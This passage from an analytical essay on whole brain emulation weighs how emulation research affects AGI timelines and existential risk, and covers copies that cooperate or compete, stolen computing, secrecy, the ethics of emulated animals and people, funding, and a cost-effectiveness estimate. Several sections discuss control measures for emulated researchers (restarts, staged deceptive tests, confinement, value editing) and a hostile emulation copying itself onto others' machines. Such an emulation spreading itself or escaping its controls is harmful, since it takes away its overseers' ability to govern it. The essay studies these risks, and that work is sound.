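| F₁, neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| F₂, $100 million as a share of annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| F₁ × F₂ | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% value for F₁ is little more than a guess. The memo's author thinks the list of innovations suggests 20% over the whole history of AI, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The author also argues that because AI research and development costs $100–200 billion a year and the relevant neuroscience only $2–4 billion, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more neuroscience if it contributed much more than 2%. But companies under pressure to release products may well neglect research that takes 15 years to pay off. The 3% is an average over these possibilities, and the author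 considers zero the most likely value.

F₂ is uncertain too, but this matters less. The memo puts annual spending at $0.5 billion, $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion in different places, for slightly different definitions of the field. Across that range, the central estimate varies only from about a quarter of a day to two days.

A more serious problem is that the memo assumes a dollar spent on emulation helps AI exactly as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The essay argues that emulation research helps AI more than average, because it deliberately looks for whatever produces human intelligence. The memo does allow for a breakthrough, supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something that saves AI researchers five years. That averages one year per decade, which could explain the F₁ of 10%. But the calculation still assigns emulation only its proportional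 share of the discovery.

Suppose instead that a $100 million programme had a 1% chance of making the discovery by itself. The expected acceleration would then be 18 days. This average is also misleading, because the programme would either bring AGI forward by five years or not affect its timing at all.

Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than $100 million. At the memo's central rate, each $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks. The memo doesn't extend its estimate this far, and much of the money would go to microscopes and laboratory staff, which wouldn't help AI developers. Still, while one day seems a reasonable guess for how much a modest brain-mapping programme would speed up AGI, it seems a poor guide to the effect of a project with a real chance of producing an emulation.

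### One dangerous transition or two

The second worry applies even if the research has no effect on AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares a world that develops emulation first with a world that develops designed AI first. Emulations have some advantages as a first step, since they might inherit human motives and would probably be easier to understand than an artificial mind. But somebody would presumably still build designed AI, because it could become more capable than any copy of a human brain. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to superintelligent AI, rather than only the second. Bostrom also worries that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying anybody's character. The essay raises a similar concern about partial emulations.

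Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, likewise describes emulation as "not a stable resting point". She presents it as something that may help people build safe AI. Whether two transitions are worse than one therefore depends on how much the first improves the second. Let r_D be the risk of catastrophe if designed AI comes first, r_E the risk from the arrival of emulations, and r_L the risk from designed AI that arrives later. Emulation first is safer if

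r_E + (1 − r_E) × r_L < r_D

For example, suppose designed AI carries a 20% risk if it comes first, and that help from emulations would halve this to 10%. If the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk of its own, the total risk is 14.5%, which is lower than the 20% without emulations. If it carries a 15% risk, the total rises to 23.5%. Emulations reduce the total only if their own arrival carries a risk below about 11%. These numbers are invented and nobody can measure the real ones, but the example illustrates that emulations have to make later AI much safer to justify a risky transition of their own.

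The comparison also assumes a choice between emulation and designed AI. If designed AI comes first, as most forecasts suggest, emulation can't prevent that transition, and any new risks from emulation would add to those of designed AI.

### Copies that cooperate and copies that compete

The dangers of a world of emulations depend partly on how copies treat one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, the summary of an Oxford seminar, he compares these "superorganisms" with social insects and with the cells of a body.

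Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one engineer. A copy that finishes its task may agree to be deleted, because the other 999 share its memories and will continue its projects. If its copies accept this, the company can immediately reuse its computers for the next job, while a rival whose copies all insist on surviving has to keep paying for them. Copies willing to be deleted would therefore tend to spread. Most people might refuse deletion, but only a few of those chosen for copying would need to accept it.

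Shulman thinks groups like this could override human values, since they would be very capable and unusually well coordinated. But he thinks they could also help solve global coordination problems. For instance, a treaty might be easier to enforce if both sides trusted inspectors who were all copies of the same incorruptible person. The argument is theoretical, and it is unclear how long copies would keep feeling like one group once their experiences diverged. Still, it complicates the proposal to run many copies of a trusted AI researcher, because those copies would be the sort of group Shulman describes.

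Robin Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias with *Shulman On Superorgs*. The Singularity Institute published the paper, and Hanson's post treats it as an extra argument for a view held there, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson instead uses supply and demand to forecast many competing copies. If an emulation costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10, its owner can profit by running another. Other owners do the same until there are so many workers that wages fall close to $1, which is why he forecasts subsistence wages. Biological people couldn't live on such wages, and Hanson lists job losses among the things that need preparation.

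He doesn't regard this as a catastrophe. According to Foresight Institute's summary of his 2023 talk, he describes a world without pain, hunger or disease, in which emulations have beautiful virtual bodies and better art and stories than we do. Whether that world is good depends partly on the welfare of the copies. For everyone else, the main danger is probably the speed of the transition he expects.

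His forecast also depends on cheap emulations, and the first ones would cost far too much to replace workers. By the time emulations cost less than human workers, designed AI would probably cost even less and would already have pushed wages down.

### Stolen computers and the order of research

An emulation needs only computing power to multiply, so the danger depends heavily on who controls the computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors. If processor time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics. A state could then run stolen emulations of another country's experts, or a hostile emulation could break into other people's machines and fill them with copies of itself.

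The first emulations would be hard to spread this way because each would need roughly 20,000 GPUs, and stealing that many would be difficult to hide. The danger would grow if distillation worked as well as its supporters hope, because a copy that needed only 15 GPUs could run unnoticed in almost any data centre.

Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. According to the memo, all the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else, and 1% of them could run 50. That would be a slow start, but each year of delay increases the number of copies that could appear at once. But rushing might produce the partial emulations that the essay warns about.

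Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anybody fully understands them, because there would be more emulations at the start. Presumably scans would accumulate until the models worked, and emulations of many different people could then start running at about the same time, so no one person would have a long lead. This order also suits Byrnes, who wants wiring maps before anyone understands how the cortex learns.

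A stock of finished scans would add to the risk of a sudden arrival that the 2008 roadmap warned about, because it would make the jump to emulation even quicker once the neural models were ready. Sandberg built his Monte Carlo model partly to study such problems, including how fast emulation could go from primitive to mature.

### Secrecy, security and what projects have adopted

At the 2023 workshop, Lisa Thiergart argued that technical insights from emulation research should stay confidential. She thought spreading information about advanced technology widely could lead to the downfall of society, and wanted to explore more cautious ways of sharing it. By contrast, Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open methods and free software, because they think openness makes emulation safer as long as the computers that run it are secure. If computers can't be made secure, they think openness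 may be more dangerous.

Both recommendations could be right, because they address different risks. Publishing a complete method would make it harder for one group to monopolise emulation, but it would also give AI developers the method. A project could try to limit both risks by publishing wiring maps and withholding what it learned about the update rules, but other researchers could not then check the part of the model most likely to be wrong.

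Sandberg advised the workshop to consider ethics and security early in development. This takes few resources compared with the rest of the work and has few obvious drawbacks. A laboratory could practise on a mouse, for example by encrypting the scan and recording every copy that anyone runs, long before there are emulated people who could be stolen.

Foresight Institute's report names no programme that has adopted any of these safeguards. None of its summaries of the eight projects proposed at the workshop includes a plan for confidentiality or computer security. One group says it is taking ethical considerations and potential risks into account in its work, but the summary doesn't explain how. The organisers put the talks online, including the one in which Thiergart called for confidentiality.

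## The ethics of making and running emulations

In every serious plan, researchers emulate animals before people, so a programme would face its first ethical questions long before it scanned a human brain. For example, a laboratory that practised its security measures on an emulated mouse would have to decide how to treat the mouse.

### Emulated animals

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. His principle, as quoted by BioEdge, is that researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the animal or person it copies, and treat it accordingly.

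Sandberg argues that researchers should act as if an emulated mouse might feel pain, though he doesn't claim that it does. They may torture the mouse if they wrongly assume that it feels nothing, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some effort on its comfort. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, and adds that researchers might have to enrich the mice's virtual surroundings if these turn out to be boring.

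In the forum discussion *Ethics of brain emulation*, one reader of Sandberg's draft objects that he writes about suffering in software without defining suffering. The complaint is fair, but people also protect real animals without an agreed definition. A bigger weakness of Sandberg's approach is that an emulation gets only as much protection as its original. Most laboratories give fruit flies almost no protection, so an emulated fly would get almost none either.

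*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint posted just after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, goes too far in claiming that such emulations make digital suffering measurable. Eon's model largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger, so it contains little that could correspond to distress. Even in a better model, researchers could measure only the activity that accompanies suffering in a living animal, which would not show whether the program feels anything.

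A faulty emulation could suffer more than the original animal. Suppose a team gets one type of synapse wrong, and the circuits that normally damp down a pain signal stop working. A living mouse in that condition would weaken and die, or a vet would put it down. The emulation would carry on for as long as the computer did. If it were frozen, it might never get used to the pain, because getting used to something is a form of learning. Treating it like an ordinary mouse would then be too lax, which Sandberg's principle doesn't allow for because it takes the original as its yardstick. (A different fault might abolish pain altogether.)

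Such faults are likely, since engineers will probably find the right settings by running emulations with many wrong ones. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues in developing a working one. Bradley and Saad mention researchers who simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease on a supercomputer and remarked in passing that virtual interventions have no limitations. That attitude is probably harmless with today's models, but it would be a bad one to bring to faithful emulations. A more careful team could run each new version for a fraction of a second and check its pain pathways before letting it run longer.

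Emulation research also uses living animals, and some of the experiments may hurt them. One defence is that emulations could eventually replace laboratory animals. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* raises the problem that an emulated animal may matter as much as a real one. If it does, moving an experiment onto a computer doesn't prevent suffering unless researchers can switch off the emulation's pain without invalidating the result.

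### Whether software can feel anything

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. A faithful emulation preserves those relations, so functionalists find its moral status easy to accept, much easier than a language model's. The philosopher Robert Long presented emulations this way in a 2023 talk. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that tormenting an emulation would be wrong for the same reasons as tormenting a person, but concedes that this argument won't persuade anyone who rejects functionalism.

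One argument for functionalism imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. She would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that her experience would vanish with any one replacement. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue separately that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If they are right, what an emulation is made of matters to its moral status only if it affects those properties.

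Many specialists find such reasoning persuasive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which 66 respondents estimated the probability that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle. The median estimate was 90% and the most common was 100%. But people who study digital minds may be more inclined than other researchers to believe they are possible, and possibility in principle doesn't establish that any particular emulation would have subjective experience.

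Opponents reply that computation is not enough for consciousness. A simulated rainstorm leaves the computer dry, so a simulated brain may have no experience. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes David Chalmers's answer that a simulation of something can be the real thing if being that thing depends only on functional organisation. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. Chalmers's rule doesn't settle whether consciousness also depends only on functional organisation.

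The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects that symbols in a computer, like words in a book, have meaning only because people interpret them. This objection seems weaker against an emulation with a camera and a robot body, since these would connect its internal signals to objects in the world without anyone's interpretation.

Other critics think the brain's physical material does something that ordinary emulations would miss. The physicist Roger Penrose attributes consciousness to unknown quantum processes in the brain. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suggests that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms (reported in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). If so, an emulation would need far finer detail than its proponents plan for, perhaps below the level of the neuron, to have a chance of being conscious.

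Asking an emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. It would reproduce whatever makes the original person say "I am conscious", so it would say the same thing whether or not it was conscious.

If the critics are right that emulations would feel nothing, that might be convenient for AI safety. A copy that behaved like a trusted researcher could do the same work, and nobody would have to worry about mistreating it. But a volunteer who had hoped to wake up as software would be dead.

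### The first human scan

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The comparison fits a living volunteer, but the usual plan is to preserve the brain after death. Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes after blood flow stops, though, so researchers who wanted the best possible scan would be tempted to start before the patient died. Most legal systems would probably treat that as killing, or at best as assisted dying.

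Informed consent would be difficult because doctors could only guess at the first volunteer's outcome based on animals. The volunteer would also have to consider outcomes worse than death. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might not be allowed to switch such an emulation off, and it is unclear whether they could store it and try again with a better model. Keeping one damaged emulation running would cost about $350 million a year, by the LessWrong memo's central estimate.

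A volunteer could leave instructions in case her emulation turned out to be impaired, as patients do about life support. She might ask the team to delete any emulation that could not recognise her family. But the emulation would bear the consequences, and it might want to live even if it were confused and badly impaired.

People who are already dying have the least to lose, so they are the most defensible first volunteers. But using emulations for AI safety requires people with decades of good conduct and minds still sharp enough to supervise AI. A retired judge with incurable cancer might meet both requirements, but few people would. A healthy 45-year-old AI researcher might instead volunteer because she thinks AGI is close. If her colleagues had told her that humanity's survival might depend on her, an ethics board would have to ask whether she could freely refuse. It would have more reason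 to worry if the laboratory running the scan also employed her.

### Whether the volunteer survives

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes loading a scan of a brain into a computer from replacing the brain one part at a time. The two methods lead to opposite intuitions about whether the person survives.

The pessimistic argument starts with a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed. The volunteer gets up and goes home, while an emulation of her starts running in the next room. She is the one who went home, so the emulation must be somebody else. Destroying her brain during the scan would not turn that other person into her. Destructive uploading would therefore kill her and create a new person with her memories.

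The optimistic argument, that a person could survive a destructive brain scan, starts with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of a patient's brain each month with electronic parts that work the same way, and she stays awake and notices no change. After 100 months her brain is entirely artificial, but there was no month in which she died. If she survives this, she should also survive a version that takes a week or a minute, and a destructive scan looks like the fastest version.

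Each argument makes a questionable assumption. The pessimist assumes that only one of the two people leaving the laboratory can be a continuation of the volunteer, but a person who split in two might continue as both. The optimist assumes that changes too small to matter individually can't matter together, but a heap of sand disappears if someone keeps removing grains, even though no single grain makes the difference. The first volunteers won't be able to choose the gradual method, because the roadmaps plan to scan dead tissue and nobody can replace a living brain's neurons one by one.

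Most of the safety uses don't depend on whether the original person survives as the copy. To check an AI system's work, do alignment research or be studied to learn about human values, a copy needs the person's skills and character, but it doesn't need to be a continuation of that person (success level 6c). Survival does matter to people who want to upload themselves to keep up with AI or to live through a catastrophe. If destructive uploading is death, they don't get what they wanted, even if an emulation with their memories is glad to exist.

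Whether the emulation is the same person as the volunteer also affects consent. If it is, it agreed to the project before the scan, but a new person would never have been asked. Chomanski adds that if identity carries over, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before being scanned, as they might take out insurance before an operation. A new person would have had no chance to do this.

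### What owners could do to a copy

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation, change its mental states or copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski compares the emulation's dependence on others to a small child's, though the emulation might have an adult's mind and never outgrow that dependence.

Pausing has consequences when the program restarts, though it seems the mildest of these powers because a paused program presumably feels nothing. An emulated woman paused for ten years would find that her children had grown up without her. If the owner never sets a restart date, pausing is hard to distinguish from deletion.

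How bad it is to delete an emulation depends on what other copies exist. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. His revulsion at deleting an emulated brain applies in full when it is the last copy. Deleting a copy that started running five minutes ago does seem less serious, since it destroys almost nothing that its twin lacks, but after a year of separate work and friendships, deletion destroys a year of somebody's life. Bradley and Saad take a stricter view and count the many deleted versions of an emulation as distinct persons, so each deletion would need its own justification.

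They don't think backups solve the problem. Somebody would have to decide when to make backups and guarantee that nobody deleted them too. Starting a backup also creates another person with the same claims. Duplication raises mundane questions as well, such as whether each copy gets an equal share of the original's savings and whether a stored backup gets a share.

Employers could at first avoid forced labour at little extra cost. In the LessWrong memo, paying an emulation a professional's wage of $200 an hour would add only 0.5% to 2.5% to the computing cost. Letting it keep running after the job ends would cost much more, because a retired emulation would need as much computing as a working one. As computing gets cheaper, retirement becomes affordable, but wages become a larger share of the total cost, so employers have more reason not to pay them.

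Training a cheaper model on years of a copy's experience would require particularly intrusive labour from the copy, because the developer would record everything. A model trained only on peaceful years might not predict how she reacts to bereavement or betrayal, so the developer would have a reason to put her through both, perhaps many times from the same saved state. If the cheaper model then worked well, nobody would have a commercial reason to keep running her.

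### The conflict with the safety case

Institutions would want emulated researchers partly because they could copy, test, restart and direct them. Bradley and Saad illustrate what this could involve with a fictional story, set in 2080, about an emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the scans of thousands of volunteers and aligns her by trial and error. It deceives her about whether she has escaped, erases her memories after she makes bad choices and adjusts her brain until she stops making them. Engineers also make her averse to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs done to Emma, including wrongful creation, confinement and the denial of any political voice.

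Emma experiences about 10 million years in just under two calendar years. Even at five times human speed, this would take over a million emulations running at once, roughly 200 times as many as all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run. The story's scale would therefore only be possible much later, when computing is cheap, but a single copy could suffer most of the wrongs in it.

Emma also differs from the trusted volunteer in the safety proposals. She is a blend of many people, so the company has to give her values from scratch. A copy of one good person would already have that person's values and might share the project's aims. Even so, the safeguards proposed for such a copy resemble what was done to Emma.

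| Safeguard | Possible wrong | What might make it more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the copy every morning | Destroying a day of her life, or a person | Agreement before each run |
| Staged emergencies | Systematic deception | General consent to surprise tests |
| Recording every simulated neuron | Loss of all mental privacy | Sealed records that only an independent body can open |
| Keeping her off open networks | Imprisoning an innocent person | Visitors and a fixed term |
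| Editing values that drift | Brainwashing | Retiring her instead |
| Running a thousand copies | Creating a thousand people with nowhere to go afterwards | Fewer copies and money set aside for their retirement |

Most of the improvements in the last column weaken the safeguard. A copy who has agreed to surprise tests will suspect one whenever a bribe seems too good to be true, and supervisors can't count on tomorrow's restart if the copy may refuse it. Sandberg's proposal to give emulated people legal protection or ownership of their hardware would also weaken control, since a supervisor could no longer simply pause a copy who had become dangerous.

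Bradley and Saad consider several defences of Emma's treatment. One is that the company might give her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They reply, borrowing an example from Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose, and that pleasure given to later versions of Emma doesn't benefit the earlier versions that suffered. Another defence is that the company might engineer her to consent. But she can't consent to the process that produces her consent, and a person who is being deceived can't give informed consent.

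Copying a volunteer avoids the first of these consent problems, because the original could agree before anyone altered her. People do accept deception and confinement for good causes. Police officers take jobs in which they may face undercover integrity tests, and submarine crews spend months confined on board. But they can eventually resign, and nobody rewrites their opinions if they try to leave. A copy with a real right to resign would lack one of Emma's most serious grievances. She would also be harder to control, so the institution would have to rely on her character, which is supposedly why it chose her.

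The strongest defence of mistreating some copies is that it might be a lesser evil than letting AI destroy humanity. Bradley and Saad don't rule this out in principle, but they distrust it because people have often justified atrocities against outsiders by the benefit to their own group. They also point out that a company that lowers its ethical standards to beat less scrupulous rivals gives those rivals the same excuse. The defence would be more convincing for a few willing copies in an emergency than for a permanent workforce.

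### Laws and review boards

As of 2026, this literature contains no mention of a law, official guideline or ethics board that specifically covers emulations. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since philosophers rarely survey legislation. In 2013 the philosopher John Basl observed that artificial consciousness research, unlike research on animals, had no oversight designed to protect its subjects.

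Chomanski considers several ways to fill the gap. The most drastic, which he attributes to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, is to ban research on artificial consciousness. Chomanski worries that outlawing emulations would forfeit their benefits and could push the work into a black market. Another option is to license the makers of emulations, but interest groups might gain control of the licensing, as they might if parents needed licences. Having existing research ethics boards oversee emulations would be simpler, but he finds little solid evidence that those boards protect the people and animals they already cover.

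He prefers competition. Emulated people could use part of their earnings to hire one of several competing protection agencies, or choose among countries that wanted their taxes, and leave any that treated them badly. This assumes they can support themselves. The first emulated people would earn far less than their computing cost, so they couldn't hire anyone and would depend on whoever paid for their computers.

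Emulated animals couldn't sign contracts, so Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, although this would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse. Chomanski also notes that the United States' Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, so extending it to emulations would probably not protect the first emulated mammal.

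## Who pays for the work and whether more money is justified

Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that some of the technologies emulation needs, especially computing, will advance even without emulation research. High-volume scanning and methods for inferring what neurons do from images most need a funder.

How much extra money would help depends on the obstacle. If microscopes are too slow or computers too small, a funder can buy more of them, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought money would do much less to fill gaps in neuroscience. They expected large companies to wait for solid demonstrations and a plausible route to profit, and to want some assurance of owning what they paid for. An emulated worm wouldn't offer much prospect of profit or ownership. Flourish, the start-up looking for the brain's algorithms, could sell more efficient AI without emulating a brain.

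### Today's funders

Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, not counting medical research on the brain. Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period. The largest neuroscience funder is the US National Institutes of Health, whose mission is to improve the nation's health and give taxpayers a good return. In 2023 it launched an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

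The LessWrong memo's lowest figure for spending on basic neuroscience, $0.5 billion a year, is probably too low. It comes from the 2025 report, which, as the memo notes, gives no citation for it, and Schons's total works out at $0.8 billion a year. The estimates depend heavily on what counts as basic, since total spending on neuroscience, including research on diseases, is about $30 billion a year.

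Very little of this money goes to emulation. The memo's guess is that the field gets low tens of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 report's estimate that just under 500 people work on it directly. At the $150,000 a year that Schons budgets for each employee, 500 people would cost $75 million. Presumably many of them are paid from grants for other neuroscience.

Private funders have different motives. The Wellcome Trust and E11 Bio have worked on brain mapping, while Eon Systems openly pursues emulation. The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the 2025 report.

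Foresight Institute is the clearest example of a funder motivated by AI safety. It started in 2023 with prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for workshop projects, which might pay for writing a proposal but not for an experiment. Its later grants include one for Catalin Mitelut's low-fidelity models of rodents.

### Stanford's model of the human brain

The most prominent new project is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026. It will train an AI model on recordings of human brains rather than build an emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford won't disclose the amount.

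Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. Each volunteer will undergo two kinds of scan. A powerful MRI scanner locates brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow, while a helmet of magnetic sensors measures activity to the millisecond but locates it less precisely. In the first round, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

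The researchers hypothesise that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will predict brain activity in finer detail than either scan shows, perhaps rivalling implanted electrodes. This is a bold claim because, by Schons's estimate, each element of an ordinary functional MRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Many different patterns of firing would produce the same average, so the model would have to get the missing detail from another source. The team plans to test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models.

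Nobody will map how the volunteers' neurons are connected, so even a very successful model would be a simulation, or at best a low-fidelity emulation. Each person will contribute about 140 hours of recordings on average. The whole dataset will total about 14,000 hours, which is 1.4% of the million hours that Patrick Mineault compared with a trillion tokens of text at the 2024 Foresight workshop.

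The project's aims are scientific and medical, and it doesn't need an emulation to meet them. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, quotes the Stanford professor Daniel Yamins, who wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state. A model that predicted this correctly would be useful whether or not its internal connections resembled the patient's. In mid-November 2026 the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

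### What the proposed programmes would cost

The 2025 report puts the cost of emulating a small animal in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons's guide gives about $100 million for an insect programme, one of four that he considers necessary before anyone starts on a human brain.

| Programme | Cost | Years | What funders would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating an insect or fish larva | About $100 million | 3–8 | How much data a faithful emulation needs |
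| Tracing neurons without human help | $5–50 million | 3–5 | Whether maps of larger brains are affordable |
| Predicting function from structure | $50–100 million | 2–10 | Whether a scan can substitute for recordings |
| Recruiting people and collecting knowledge | Under $5 million | 2–5 | Whether the field can attract more talent |

Schons estimates that recording 50 living insect brains would cost $25 million and mapping them another $50 million. He adds $1 million for a reference map, $10 million for a virtual body and related experiments, and a reserve of $15 million. He gives no figure for the extra experiments needed to learn how connections grow and disappear, or how the brain's chemical signals interact, because he can't even guess at them. An emulation that learns would need this knowledge, so $100 million might pay only for a good emulation that can't learn.

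The third programme may be the best value, because it tests an assumption behind every plan for human emulation. Researchers would record a cubic millimetre of a living brain for about ten hours, map the same tissue with protein labels, and train an algorithm to predict the recordings from the map. Schons's target amounts to between 5 and 50 such cubes. The MICrONS consortium spent $100 million on the first cubic millimetre of mouse brain with matching recordings and wiring, but he thinks newer methods could cut the cost to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cube. He admits that the method might fail entirely, which would be worth knowing before anyone paid for a human scan.

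These budgets come from people who want the field to grow. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Schons's company coordinated the 2025 report and administered the authors' funds. Schons's figures are rough, and he describes some as guesses.

The field might struggle to spend much more money well. If half of a five-year, $100 million programme went on salaries, it would employ about 67 people, or more than one in eight of those now working directly on emulation. Those people would also need someone to direct them towards the same goal. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors, but its former leader, Steven Larson, said the project depended on other scientists' data and had no say in what they collected next. Partly for this reason, Schons favours focused research organisations, which typically employ 10 to 30 people for about five years and have specific technical targets.

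### What happened to Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Governments have already funded large brain simulation projects. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 and aimed to build a digital rodent brain. Its leader, Henry Markram, later promised a simulated human brain. Related goals became part of the EU's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

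Schons says that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. By his counts, its largest recent model covers about 2% of a rat's neurons. Nobody has produced the simulated human brain that Markram promised.

Schons thinks people who call Blue Brain a failure overlook how much the field has learned since. He also points out that nobody had a computational model of even a worm when the project started. This is a fair defence of the scientists, but it also suggests Markram's promise was premature. The project fits Sandberg and Bostrom's expectation about money, since a bigger computer could run a bigger model but couldn't supply the wiring map the team lacked.

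It makes sense to fund the work in stages. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to validate emulations of small animals first, partly to guide and justify the much larger investments that emulating mammals would require. For the programme on predicting function from structure, Schons suggests reviewing the plan after the first 10, 25 and 50 animals. These reviews would protect funders better if everyone agreed beforehand which results should end the programme.

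### The safety value of $100 million

The LessWrong memo estimates how much $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The estimate covers only a global moratorium on AI development, in which the money is useful if it brings emulation forward just enough to arrive before the moratorium collapses.

The first step is to estimate the time saved. The author assumes that emulation would take 12 months after AGI arrives, and that AI would redo most of the earlier human work. All the emulation research done before AGI would therefore save only a few weeks or months, and the author credits the $100 million with part of that time, in proportion to its share of the spending.

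| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Share of spending from the extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The author uses 0.3 months, about nine days. The next step is the chance that those nine days matter. Let T be the 12 months that emulation takes, Δ the months saved, and h the moratorium's chance of collapsing each month. The chance that it collapses during the time saved is approximately

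V = hΔe^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts 12 months on average. A much shorter one would collapse before emulations were ready in either case, and a much longer one would leave plenty of time anyway. At the best value of h,

V = Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The author reduces this to 0.3% because the moratorium is unlikely to have the ideal length. The reduction seems reasonable, since the same formula gives about 0.4% for a moratorium that lasts five years on average and 0.2% for one that lasts three months.

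The author then puts the chance of being in the right scenario at 1%. In that scenario emulations are useful and the world agrees on a moratorium. Finally, the author supposes that getting emulations in time would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

This is 0.0003 percentage points, or 0.03 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). At that rate, a billion dollars would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points, and a reduction of one percentage point would cost over $300 billion.

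If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, reducing its probability by 0.0003 percentage points would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each. Such a small reduction therefore doesn't show that the money would be wasted, but a safety donor's decision depends on whether other work on AI risk would achieve more.

The author thinks a smaller grant of $10 million might be worthwhile because it would save 0.15 months, achieving 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. However, the method in the table gives only about 0.04 months for $10 million, which would make the small grant about as cost-effective as the large one. The author expects $1 billion to do much worse, at 0.05 basis points per billion.

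### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate multiplies its inputs together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs that could be furthest from the truth therefore matter most. The optimistic and pessimistic values in the next table are illustrations, not published estimates.

| Input | Pessimistic | Memo | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months saved by $100 million | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
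| Chance that the time saved is decisive | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium happens | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Reduction in existential risk, in percentage points | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Result, in basis points per billion dollars | 0.001 | 0.3 | 90 |

The results differ by a factor of 90,000, so a donor shouldn't put much weight on the memo's exact figure. The estimate is more useful for finding out what a supporter has to believe.

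A supporter would probably try to raise the months saved first, but funding a mouse emulation before AGI would leave the memo's estimate at 0.3 basis points per billion dollars if its other inputs stayed the same. The memo's schedule allows two to four months for testing the method on mice, so having a validated mouse emulation before AGI might save three months, ten times the memo's figure. Schons expects the first mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion, which is also ten times the memo's figure. To improve on the estimate, a supporter would need to find something cheap that AI couldn't quickly redo.

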